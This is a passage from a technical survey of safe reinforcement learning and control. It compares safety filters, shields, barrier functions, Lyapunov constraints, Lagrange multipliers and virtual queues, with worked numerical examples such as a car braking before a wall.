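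Suppose a link sends one packet per slot, and two new packets arrive with probability 0.4 in each slot. If Q is the backlog and L = Q²/2, the drift (the expected change in L per slot) is at most 1.3 − 0.2Q, so the average backlog is at most 6.5 packets. The actual average is 2.8. When the queue is empty, L can only rise or stay the same, which would disqualify it as a Lyapunov function in the control sense.

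Chow and colleagues use the term for an upper bound on future constraint cost. Let d(x) be the constraint cost in state x and d₀ the budget for a run from x₀. They require a non-negative function L that is zero once the run has ended and satisfies

L(x) ≥ d(x) + Σ p(x′ ∣ x, π) L(x′), for every state x before the end

L(x₀) ≤ d₀

Here p(x′ ∣ x, π) is the probability of moving to x′ under policy π. L(x) is at least the current cost plus the expected value of L at the next step. Summing the inequality over a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L(x₀), and therefore at most d₀.

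The method starts from a policy that already meets the budget and spreads the unused part of the budget across the steps of a run. If the policy has an expected cost of 2, the budget is 5 and a run lasts 60 steps on average, the unused 3 allows an extra 0.05 per step. In each state, the sum of the present cost and the expected next L may be at most 0.05 higher under the new policy than under the old one. The learner then recalculates L and repeats the process. With exact values, every new policy meets the budget. In the grid simulation, the version given the transition probabilities performed well and stayed within the budget at every obstacle density tested, while a Lagrange-multiplier method began to exceed it as obstacles became denser.

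This condition does not guarantee stability. If no state has a constraint cost, L = 0 satisfies it for every policy, including one that circles forever or moves ever further from its goal. The control version works because every state away from the target has a positive cost, whereas here safe states have zero cost. The condition also does not show that a run will end. Chow and colleagues instead assume that every run ends within a fixed time, on the grounds that most reinforcement learning algorithms stop their runs after a time limit. Perkins and Barto's stricter condition, by contrast, guaranteed that their pendulum reached its goal.

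Chow and colleagues cite a control textbook and Neely's book on networks together, as examples of work that uses Lyapunov functions to analyse stability. They present their own use of these functions, to handle the constraints of a CMDP, as new. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) later applied this approach to continuous actions.

### Stable and robust

Brunke and colleagues describe a stable system in control as one that stays close to a desired state or converges to it. Network researchers use several weaker definitions. *Stability and Capacity Regions or Discrete Time Queueing Networks* (2010) compares four. The weakest requires only that the expected backlog grow more slowly than time, so a queue that grows as the square root of time counts as stable, even though it holds 1,000 packets after a million slots. Even under the strongest definition, a queue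 can occasionally be very long. The example queue above exceeds 20 packets in about 3 of every 10,000 slots, so a buffer with room for 20 would sometimes lose data.

In machine learning, "stable" often describes the training instead of the system. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that larger safety penalties made training unstable for a drone, where "unstable" refers to the learning algorithm and not to the drone's flight.

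The fields differ in a similar way over the word "robust". Roboticists often train a policy in simulators with randomly varied friction, delays and disturbances. If friction varies evenly between 0.4 and 1, and the robot falls whenever friction is below 0.43, the policy succeeds in 95 percent of simulations. Its trainers may well call it robust, but a control engineer who had to guarantee success over the whole range would reject it.

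### Do the differences matter?

Some differences, such as "controller" versus "policy", are only in terminology. The constraints differ in substance because harms accumulate differently. If a network drops a packet, the sender can often send it again, and a customer may care only about the share of packets that arrive. A collision may injure someone, and later safe trips do not undo the injury.

Other harms fall in between. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The driver can use more energy on one stretch and less on another, but energy saved on one trip cannot make up for running out on the next, so every trip must stay within its energy budget.

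A field does not always face only one kind of harm. Some robot parts wear out gradually, so a limit on average wear can make sense. Even in networks, a limit on average losses is suitable only when the losses are spread out. Under Tong and Brown's aggressive reading of the contract, however, the losses fell hardest on customers who called at the busiest times.

According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety but less reward, so the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the task needs. Researchers do not always match the constraint to the harm. In Chow and colleagues' main test, the simulated vehicle could drive through an average of five obstacles per run and still count as safe. That limit would be reasonable if the obstacles were patches of rough ground, but not if they were pedestrians.

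## Is overriding an unsafe action one idea or several?

Instead of relying on the learner to respect a safety constraint, many engineers put a separate component between it and the machine. The component tests each proposed action and changes it if it would make a violation unavoidable. Hans and colleagues' backup policy for the gas turbine had this role, and eight other designs have much the same purpose:

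| Design | Date | Field | Knowledge it needs | Response to an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | 1980s | control of discrete-event systems | finite model of the plant | disable the event |
| Reference governor | around 1990 | control | model of the plant with its controller | adjust the command |
| Simplex | 1990s | real-time computing | a trusted controller and the region where it works | switch to that controller |
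| Reachability-based supervisor | 2011 | control, robotics | equations and a bound on the disturbance | switch to the safest policy |
| Control barrier function | 2014 | control, robotics | equations and a barrier function | nearest action that meets a condition |
| Shield | 2015, for learners 2017 | formal verification | finite model and written rules | remove or replace the action |
| Safety layer | 2018 | machine learning | records of single steps | nearest action under a learned model |
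| Predictive safety filter | 2018 | control | model and a small safe set | nearest action that leaves a safe plan |

The three oldest designs did not involve learning. Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control for systems such as factory lines, which move between a finite number of states when events occur. Their supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. A reference governor acts one stage earlier than the other designs, adjusting the command sent to an already stable controller, such as the target speed given to a cruise control. Lui Sha and colleagues designed Simplex so that engineers could try new control software on a running system, with a simple controller ready to take over.

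Gillula and Tomlin did something similar for a learner in 2011. They used a model to compute a safe set and a policy that stays inside it, and this policy could override the learner, according to *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018). Wabersich and Zeilinger's own predictive safety filter builds on that work.

Overriding an unsafe action has other names too. Aerospace engineers call it run time assurance, the subject of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) uses the term online action correction for a car merging onto a motorway. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending such overrides to an AI system's replies in conversation.

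### Who cited whom

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learners. Its 24 references include the 2015 paper that first proposed shields and some work on control with logical rules, but not Ramadge and Wonham, Simplex, reachability-based supervisors or barrier functions. None of the 20 references in Dalal and colleagues' paper on the safety layer concerns these designs or shielding. The closest is a 2017 method that corrects a robot arm's actions using constraints written by hand.

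Wabersich and Zeilinger cite Gillula and Tomlin, and a 2007 paper on barrier functions by Wieland and Allgöwer. They also cite Achiam and colleagues, and García and Fernández, so they had read about safe learning outside control. They do not cite the work most like their own, namely Simplex, shielding and the safety layer, although preprints of the last two were already public.

Control engineers had also duplicated one another's work. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Bony and Brezis rediscovered the theorem around 1970, and the inventors of barrier certificates apparently did so again in the 2000s. Reachability methods, barrier functions and predictive filters then developed relatively independently for about two decades, according to *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues,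 2023). *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) attributes some of this duplication to differences in terminology and background.

The reference lists now overlap. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work on barrier functions as well as Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites shields built from reachable sets. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on a filter that assists racing drivers, cites barrier functions, predictive filters and a form of shielding. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats reachability and barrier functions as a single subject.

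### The shared correction

Most of the newer designs fit one formula, which Brunke and colleagues use for safety filters and shielding alike:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over the available actions u

subject to f(x, u, w) ∈ Ω, for every disturbance w within the bound

Here u_L is the learner's proposed action and Ω is the safe set. If the proposed action keeps the next state in Ω, it is already the nearest safe action, so it is applied unchanged.

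The safe set is usually smaller than the set of allowed states because it excludes the states that Hans and colleagues called supercritical. Hsu and colleagues note that some safe set is usually easy to find, since a robot that stands still in a static room will never collide with anything. It is harder to find one large enough for the robot to do its job.

The formula applies, for example, to a car that is 11 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller sets a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the safe set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10. The car now needs 10 metres to stop and has 11, so its current state is in the safe set.

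The learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car would be 9.99 metres from the wall, travelling at 10.2 m/s, and would need 10.40 metres to stop. With full braking from then on, it would hit the wall at about 2 m/s. If it keeps its present speed instead, it will be 10 metres from the wall and need exactly that distance to stop. Any positive acceleration takes the car out of the safe set, so the nearest safe action is zero acceleration.

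Choosing the safe action closest to the learner's proposal at each step does not always minimise the total correction. For example, if the car keeps its speed for one more step, it must then brake fully for two seconds. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that minimises the total change to the learner's actions over all future time. They point out that this is rarely possible, because the filter would have to know what the learner will propose later.

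### Finding the safe set

**Reachability analysis** computes the set by working backwards from failure. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, here the distance to the wall, which is negative after a crash. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible:

V(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }

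This resembles the Bellman equation, with the worst future margin in place of the sum of rewards. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V is the distance minus v²/10, which is 11 − 100/10 = 1 metre. If a wet road could reduce the braking to 4 m/s², V would be 11 − 100/8 = −1.5 metres, and no controller could guarantee that the car stops in time.

The method finds the largest possible safe set, but it normally requires solving the equation on a grid, which is easy for the car and impractical for the running robot. Brunke and colleagues report that a modified version worked for a ten-dimensional quadrotor tracking problem.

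Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by solving the same problem for a finite number of states, as a game against the environment. One standard method starts with every state that is not a failure and repeatedly deletes any state from which every action could lead outside the remaining set. When no more states can be deleted, those left form the safe set, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the winning region.

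**Control barrier functions** avoid the grid if the engineer can supply a suitable function h that is at least zero exactly on the safe set. Nagumo's theorem says that the system stays inside if h does not fall when the system is at the edge. Ames and colleagues require more, a condition that holds throughout the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

α is the fastest rate at which the system may use up its remaining margin. (In the general theory, any suitable increasing function of h can replace αh.) For the car, h is the distance minus v²/10, so dh/dt = −v − va/5, where a is the acceleration. At 10 m/s with a margin of 1 metre, the condition becomes −10 − 2a ≥ −α, or a ≤ (α − 10)/2. If α is 1 per second, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. If α is 10 per second, it may hold its speed but not accelerate.

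Some earlier barrier methods required that h never decrease anywhere in the set, which corresponds to α = 0. The car would then have to brake fully however far away the wall was. The newer condition also allows fast computation. For many mechanical systems it is linear in the action, so a small quadratic program (an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints) can find the nearest permissible action. Ames, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

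The hard part is finding h. If the engineer uses the distance to the wall as h, its rate of change is −v. This does not depend on the acceleration, so the condition puts no limit on the action. An extension called the exponential barrier function also uses the second derivative. With both of its rates set to 1 per second, it requires braking at 9 m/s², which is more than the car's brakes can supply. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) describe limits on the available action as a notable difficulty for barrier functions.

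Ames and colleagues give a method for constructing h that respects such limits. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, calculates where it would take the system, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and h is the distance minus v²/10, the same function that reachability analysis gives. A poorer manoeuvre would give a smaller safe set.

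**Predictive safety filters** use MPC and never compute the safe set explicitly. As in tube MPC, each plan must respect the limits and end in a known safe set, called the terminal set, but the filter chooses the plan whose first action is nearest to the learner's proposal. The safe set is all states from which some plan meets these requirements. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. No plan that starts with +2 ends there, but one that starts with 0 and then brakes fully for 20 steps does.

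The filter has to plan far enough ahead. In ten steps the car can lose only 5 m/s, so a filter that plans ten steps ahead would find no plan even though the car is safe. If Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter finds no new plan, it continues with the last valid one.

A test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. With the filter, the learner succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of practice, and never broke the limit, whereas the same learner without the filter did. The filter also intervened less often as its model improved.

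### One car, several answers

The designs respond differently to the same proposal of +2 m/s²:

| Design | Acceleration at 11 metres | First intervention at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer that checks only distance | +2 | 1 metre from the wall |
| Nearest safe action | 0 | 11.4 metres |
| Barrier function, rate 10 per second | 0 | 11.4 metres |
| Barrier function, rate 1 per second | −4.5 | 24 metres |
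| Switch to the backup controller | −5 | 11.4 metres |

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three recent designs by the states in which each leaves the learner's action unchanged. By that measure, the slow barrier function restricts the car far more than a switch does, because it starts to act more than twice as far from the wall. But it acts gently at first, while the switch brakes fully at once. In this example, the switch would brake fully for six steps, allow one acceleration of +2, and then brake fully until the car stopped.

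Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues used a switching filter to balance a simulated pendulum. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but near the edge of the safe set the motor command switched rapidly between the desired action and the backup. A barrier function gives a smoother command because its condition tightens gradually.

A barrier function with a high rate can fail on a computer that acts only at intervals. At a rate of 20 per second, it lets the car accelerate at up to 5 m/s². It would therefore allow the learner's +2 m/s², and the car would leave the safe set before the next decision. The theory assumes continuous correction, and Hsu and colleagues warn that designers have to account for what happens between steps.

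The safety layer is the odd one out. It uses nearly the same formula as the others but checks only whether the next state is allowed. A neural network takes the state s and returns a vector g(s), which predicts how each part of the action will change a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or minus the distance to a wall:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

If the limit on c is C and the learner proposes μ, the corrected action is

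a = μ − λ g(s), with λ = max{ 0, [ c(s) + g(s) · μ − C ] / [ g(s) · g(s) ] }

This takes three lines of code, provided that only one limit matters at a time. But one step ahead, the car is still 9.99 metres from the wall, so the layer leaves +2 unchanged. Dalal and colleagues recognised the problem of inertia and added a margin by moving the limit inwards. A one-metre margin would not prevent the crash, because at 1.5 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the formula would require braking at 100 m/s², twenty times what the car can do. The margin has to cover the whole stopping distance, and choosing it correctly amounts to finding a safe set.

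### Finite models and continuous ones

Shields work with a finite model, which lets engineers state rules that involve time. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and after every change the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. Since 6 litres could enter in that time, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. Adding a short record of the valve's position to the state, alongside the water level, turns the three-second rule into an ordinary safe set. The resulting game has 602 states, and their program built the shield in under a second.

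For a continuous system, the finite model must group states and assume the worst about each group. If the groups for the car are 1 metre and 1 m/s wide, the car's state shares a group with one in which it is 11 metres away and moving at almost 11 m/s. In that state the car would need about 12.1 metres to stop, so the shield would treat both states as unsafe. A finer division would fix this but require more states.

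"Nearest" also has no obvious meaning when the choice is between opening and closing a valve. The basic shield replaces an unsafe action with any fixed safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner rank several actions. The shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one, so the ranking determines the choice, as distance does in the formula.

### Proofs and estimates

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rules if the real system behaves as the finite model allows. Dalal and colleagues estimate their model from data and prove only that their formula gives the safe action nearest to the proposed one under that model.

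The safety layer still prevented every violation in four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, while penalties in the reward did not. But the layer first needed 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and the result excludes those episodes, some of which could end in a violation. On a real plant, Dalal and colleagues envisage setting the limit conservatively and handing over to a cautious controller whenever the system crosses it.

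An error in the model may also push the system out of its safe set. If that set is the largest possible one, then by definition nothing can guarantee a way back. A smaller set leaves some margin for recovery. For example, if the engineer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², the smaller set requires 12.5 metres, so the car at 11 metres is outside it. The real brakes can still stop the car 1 metre from the wall, and it re-enters the smaller set once its speed falls to about 6.3 m/s. The theory of barrier functions covers such a return, provided the necessary action is available.

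Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, built a similar recovery into the predictive filter, because small deviations from the model could leave the original filter without a valid plan. The new filter relaxes the limits just enough to find a plan, then steers the system back to where the original filter works. Its proof is based on barrier functions. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2025), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, added learning to this combination of predictive filter and barrier functions.

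Other recent designs give up some certainty to handle systems that nobody can model exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) plans with a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty. Some researchers instead learn reachability values from data. Brunke and colleagues point out that an error in a learned barrier condition can make a filter certify an unsafe action.

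### What the learner learns

In principle, a filter need not make the final policy any worse. Hsu and colleagues show that if a filter uses the largest safe set and changes only actions that lead out of it, the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy. This is because the filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe. The result does not carry over to filters that use smaller safe sets or slow barrier functions, since these filters also change some safe actions.

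In practice the learner has to find that policy, and what the designer tells it about a correction affects what it learns. Suppose the learner proposes +2 and the car carries out 0. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the value of +2. The first credits +2 with the reward that followed, so nothing teaches the learner to prefer 0, and it may keep proposing +2 indefinitely. The second penalizes +2, which discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy will make none. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

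Punishing a learner for unsafe actions can also keep it from finding the best behavior. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding another moving robot. It found the best path only when it proposed three ranked actions and received no punishment for the unsafe ones. Versions with punishment, or with only one proposed action, settled on a longer route.

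A shield can also give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner then needs no penalty for choosing unsafe actions, but because it never tries them, its estimates of their value will still be its initial guesses if someone removes the shield.

To the learner, the filter is part of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that learning still converges if the learner can see the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open, and the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. A predictive filter that updates its model during training does not meet the second condition, because the same proposal in the same state may lead to a different action later.

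Filters often speed up learning in experiments. In Dalal and colleagues' spaceship simulation, the ship earned a reward only when it reached its target, and it learned the task only with the safety layer. That comparison favours the layer because every violation restarted the attempt, so the unfiltered learner rarely got far enough to earn a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues saw faster learning in most of their tests, but in an Atari submarine game the shield enforced its rules without changing the learner's performance.

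## Are Lagrange multipliers and virtual queues the same method?

For a limit on average cost, Lagrange multipliers and virtual queues do the same calculation in different units. A safety filter is poorly suited to such a limit because no single action breaks it. Most methods instead adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty per unit of cost, as the system runs. Network engineers keep a virtual queue, which tracks how far the system has exceeded the limit so far.

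### Deriving the price

Let R(π) and C(π) be the average reward and cost of policy π, and d the budget. The Lagrangian charges λ for each unit of cost above the budget and pays λ for each unit below it:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ]

As in Beutler and Ross's method, a fixed λ leaves an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L at that price. It is never lower than the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget pays no charge. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the most useful price gives the lowest bound. If π_λ is the best policy at price λ, the slope of D is d − C(π_λ), and a downhill step of size α gives

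λ ← max{ 0, λ + α [ C(π_λ) − d ] }

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and falls while the policy is below it. It stops falling at zero because a negative multiplier would reward the learner for increasing the constrained quantity.

### Deriving the counter

Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, starts from a queue. In each time slot a controller observes random conditions, such as the quality of a radio channel, and chooses an action with reward r and cost c. The virtual queue Z behaves as if c units of work arrived in each slot and the system could clear d of them:

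Z ← max{ 0, Z + c − d }

If Z starts at zero, the total overspend after t slots is at most Z, so the average cost is at most d + Z/t. The budget therefore holds in the long run if Z grows more slowly than t.

To keep Z small, Neely uses the Lyapunov function Z²/2. Squaring the update shows that in one slot

change in Z²/2 ≤ ½ (c − d)² + Z (c − d)

A controller that minimised only the last term would always choose the cheapest action while Z is positive. The drift-plus-penalty rule therefore gives the reward a weight V and chooses the action that minimises

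Z c − V r

This is the same as maximising r − (Z/V)c, which is the priced reward from before with λ = Z/V. Dividing the counter's update by V gives

λ ← max{ 0, λ + (1/V)(c − d) }

So the virtual queue divided by V is the multiplier, with step size 1/V. Huang and Neely (2009), in *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization*, had already shown that running a network with random conditions amounts to running a known optimisation method that updates the multipliers from one randomly drawn state at a time.

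The one real difference is that the present action affects conditions in the next slot in a CMDP but not in these network models. A CMDP learner therefore also needs value functions to estimate an action's later effects.

### Two actions and a budget

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, another earns 0.4 at no cost, and the budget allows an average cost of 0.5 per step. The step size is 0.1, so V is 10. With the multiplier at λ, the first action is worth 1 − λ, and the learner takes it as long as λ is below 0.6. Each time, it exceeds the budget by 0.5 and λ rises by 0.05, going from 0 to 0.6 in 12 steps. The learner then takes the second action, which lowers λ to 0.55. From there the two actions alternate, for an average reward of 0.7.

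The learner exceeds the budget throughout the climb and never makes up for it. Its total overspend stays at about 6, the size of the virtual queue, and only the effect on the average fades. The average cost is 0.55 after 120 steps and 0.505 after 1,200. A smaller step size makes the climb longer:

| Step size | V | Steps in the climb | Total overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
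| 0.01 | 100 | 120 | 60 |

Large steps can make the learner miss a better action, which the example with two actions does not show. A third action that earns 0.72 at a cost of exactly 0.5 is the best choice only when the multiplier is between 0.56 and 0.64. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier climbs to 0.6 and stays there, so the learner earns 0.72. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier jumps between 0.5 and 0.75, so the learner keeps alternating between the other two actions and earns 0.7 on average.

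Neely proves in general that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most B/V, where B is a bound on the average of ½(c − d)², while the queue can grow in proportion to V. In the example B is 0.125, so the shortfall is at most 0.0125 with a step size (1/V) of 0.1 and 0.0625 with a step size of 0.5. The controller needs a V ten times larger and about a hundred times as many slots to reduce the errors in both reward and cost tenfold.

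In a data network, the queue may consist of real packets, so a longer queue means more delay. Huang and Neely found that the backlog nearly always stays close to a fixed level, V times the multiplier, and that most of it serves only to keep the weight on the constraint high. They therefore replaced most of the backlog with imaginary packets. In the two-action example, this corresponds to starting the counter at 6 instead of 0, which removes the initial climb.

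In a simulation of five queues in a row with V at 1,000, the standard rule kept about 15,000 packets waiting. The modified rule kept about 240, and the network still used close to the minimum energy. But the controller has to find the right level first, and the method drops some packets, fewer than one in 10,000 in this simulation.

### When the right price is not enough

With a multiplier of 0.6, the costly and free actions are worth the same, so the best policy here is a random mixture of the kind Beutler and Ross described, taking each action half the time.

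If the learner had to commit to one of these two actions, its highest reward within the budget would be 0.4. The lowest upper bound from any multiplier would still be 0.7. Optimisation researchers call this difference of 0.3 a duality gap. Randomising closes it, because a mixture of two policies can achieve any weighted average of their results.

For finite systems, a zero duality gap follows from the linear program over state-action frequencies. Paternain and colleagues extended the result to continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), assuming bounded rewards and at least one policy that strictly satisfies every constraint. The result is useful because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

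The theorem covers the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy. However, the learner still has to find the best policy for each value of the multiplier, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

A zero gap also guarantees nothing about costs during training or the policy in use when training stops. If the two-action learner stops and keeps its latest policy, it will either use twice the budget or earn 0.4 for ever. Neely describes the same behaviour in linear programs, where the rule picks only extreme values and only their average over time gives the solution.

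### Several routes to one update

Researchers arrived at this update from different problems. Platt and Barr studied a continuous version for neural networks in 1988. Network engineers began with rules that kept real queues stable, and later extended them to account for rewards and energy use.

In control theory, Borkar's *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005) combined a multiplier with a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which adjusts the policy. The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes slowest, so the multiplier is almost constant while the other two learn. The base-station scheduler that Borkar later co-wrote with Salodkar and Karandikar uses a multiplier of this kind as each user's penalty on delay.

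Deep-learning researchers added Lagrange multipliers to their own algorithms, and these versions became a standard baseline. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the convergence proofs for these algorithms also rely on updating the multiplier slowly. Slow updates allow the kind of lag that Achiam and colleagues saw when they compared a multiplier method with CPO.

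### Damping the price

The two-action learner switches as soon as the multiplier passes 0.6. A neural network changes gradually, and the multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at its limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost falls below the limit, the multiplier drops too far, and the cycle repeats.

Platt and Barr had shown that such a system obeys the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Take a policy with one parameter x, which is also its cost. Its reward is 3x − x²/2 and the cost limit is 1. If learning follows the gradients,

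dx/dt = 3 − x − λ

dλ/dt = x − 1

except that λ stays at zero until x passes the limit. Combining the two gives

d²x/dt² + dx/dt + (x − 1) = 0

where the middle term is the friction. If x and λ start at zero, the cost climbs to 2.09, more than twice the limit, then falls to 0.82 and oscillates towards 1.

Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, because it responds to the accumulated error. Engineers usually combine it with a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The combination is PID control, one of the most common methods in industry. Their new rule sets the price after each round of training to

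λ = max{ 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ }

Here Δ is the cost minus its limit, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The total I is updated by I ← max{ 0, I + Δ }, so it is a virtual queue, with K_I in place of 1/V. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary multiplier.

In the example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 3 raises the damping coefficient from 1 to 4. The cost then peaks at 1.44 and returns to the limit without oscillating. But the net cumulative excess over the limit stays the same, because the multiplier has to end at 2 and only the integral term can supply that value once the cost is at its limit.

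Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots in Safety Gym. With an ordinary multiplier, the cost overshot or oscillated in most tasks. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and in the four tasks they studied in detail it reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

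They also addressed a problem familiar from call admission, where the right multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards. They rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, and learning then proceeded almost identically over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this was a return to a simpler method for Achiam (2021), who had led the work on CPO. Tests in Safety Gym had exposed CPO's limits. However, PID control does not always have an advantage. The experiments in *Saute RL* showed no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning.

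### Virtual queues in learning theory

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, took the virtual queue from network control and used it to prove how fast a learner can meet a constraint. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, keeps two tables, much as Brown and colleagues' call-admission learner did. Q(s, a) estimates future reward, and C(s, a) estimates future utility, of which the policy must collect at least ρ per episode on average. (A cost budget fits this form if utility counts the cost avoided.) The third "Q" is a virtual queue Z, which grows while utility falls short. In each state the learner takes the action with the highest

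Q(s, a) + (Z/η) C(s, a)

where η plays the part of V. Because the table C covers later steps as well as the present one, the method works when actions affect future states.

If Z changes too often, the tables cannot adjust in time and learning may diverge, but if it changes too rarely, the learner spends a long time on bad policies. Triple-Q therefore holds Z constant for K^0.6 episodes at a time in a run of K episodes. In a run of a million episodes, Z changes about once every 4,000 episodes, or about 250 times in all.

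At each change, Triple-Q also sets its target slightly above the required utility, and this margin offsets the early violations. Suppose the two-action learner has a target average cost of 0.45 instead of 0.5. It exceeds the limit by a total of 5.5 during the climb, then stays 0.05 below it per step, so its total cost is back within budget after about 110 more steps. The lower target reduces its average reward from 0.7 to 0.67.

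Wei and colleagues prove that, over enough episodes, the expected total violation is zero or less, and that the total regret over K episodes grows as K^0.8, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per episode takes about 32 times as many episodes. Algorithms that first estimate the transition probabilities need only about four times as many, but the bounds in Wei and colleagues' comparison allow these algorithms' total violation to grow as the square root of K.

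*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) presents an earlier model-free method that has to trade regret against constraint violations. Over T steps, its bound on regret grows as T^(1/2+γ) and its bound on violations as T^(1−γ/2), so a smaller γ lowers the first and raises the second. The paper tests the method on a single-server queue.

"Zero violation" here refers to the total across episodes, so good episodes can cancel bad ones. The theorem also requires more than 10⁴² episodes, even with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a policy that exceeds the required utility by 1.

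In practice, Triple-Q learned far faster than that. On a simulated grid where the learner was allowed to hit an average of six obstacles per run, it found a good policy within the limit in about 20,000 episodes. A neural-network version learned a safe policy for a simulated robot in about 0.45 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for an earlier method called WCSAC.

After training, the learner should in theory draw one of the policies it has used at random for each episode. Storing every policy takes a lot of memory, so in the grid experiment Wei and colleagues froze the two tables and let the virtual queue keep running. The queue's changing value then varied the policy in place of the random draw, and the learner performed about as well as before.

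Later theorists treat the two traditions as one. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes Triple-Q as a Lagrange-multiplier method with a fast and a slow time scale.

By 2026, communications engineers were using multipliers again, now with neural networks. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them in a deep version of Q-learning that allocates spectrum and power, for example among a swarm of drones. They prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy that satisfies the constraints, under conditions they call mild, and report violation rates close to zero in simulated drone and disaster-relief networks. They acknowledge that such penalties cannot guarantee that a limit holds at every instant, so they use multipliers for requirements such as energy budgets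 and latency, and a separate, deterministic safety layer to keep the drones from colliding.

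## How does each field test its methods, and what do shared tests show?

A proof that a car stays in its lane and a network simulation with almost no violations are different kinds of evidence for safety. If the model is right, the proof covers every disturbance within its bound, while the simulation covers only the traffic chosen for it. But the simulation can include details that are too complicated to include in a proof.

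Control engineers usually publish a theorem with a numerical example, often a system of a few equations. Brunke and colleagues sorted the experiments in the work they reviewed into numerical examples, robot simulations and trials on real robots. Numerical examples dominated the control work on learning uncertain dynamics. Research on safer reinforcement learning relied mostly on simulators, often with a physics engine, though grid worlds were also common. Methods for certifying learned controllers, which include safety filters, were also tested mostly in simulation but had the largest share of real-robot experiments. Only a minority of the papers came with code. Brunke and colleagues object that numerical examples make it hard to judge whether a method would work in practice, and that many simulated environments resemble no existing robot and contain no randomness.

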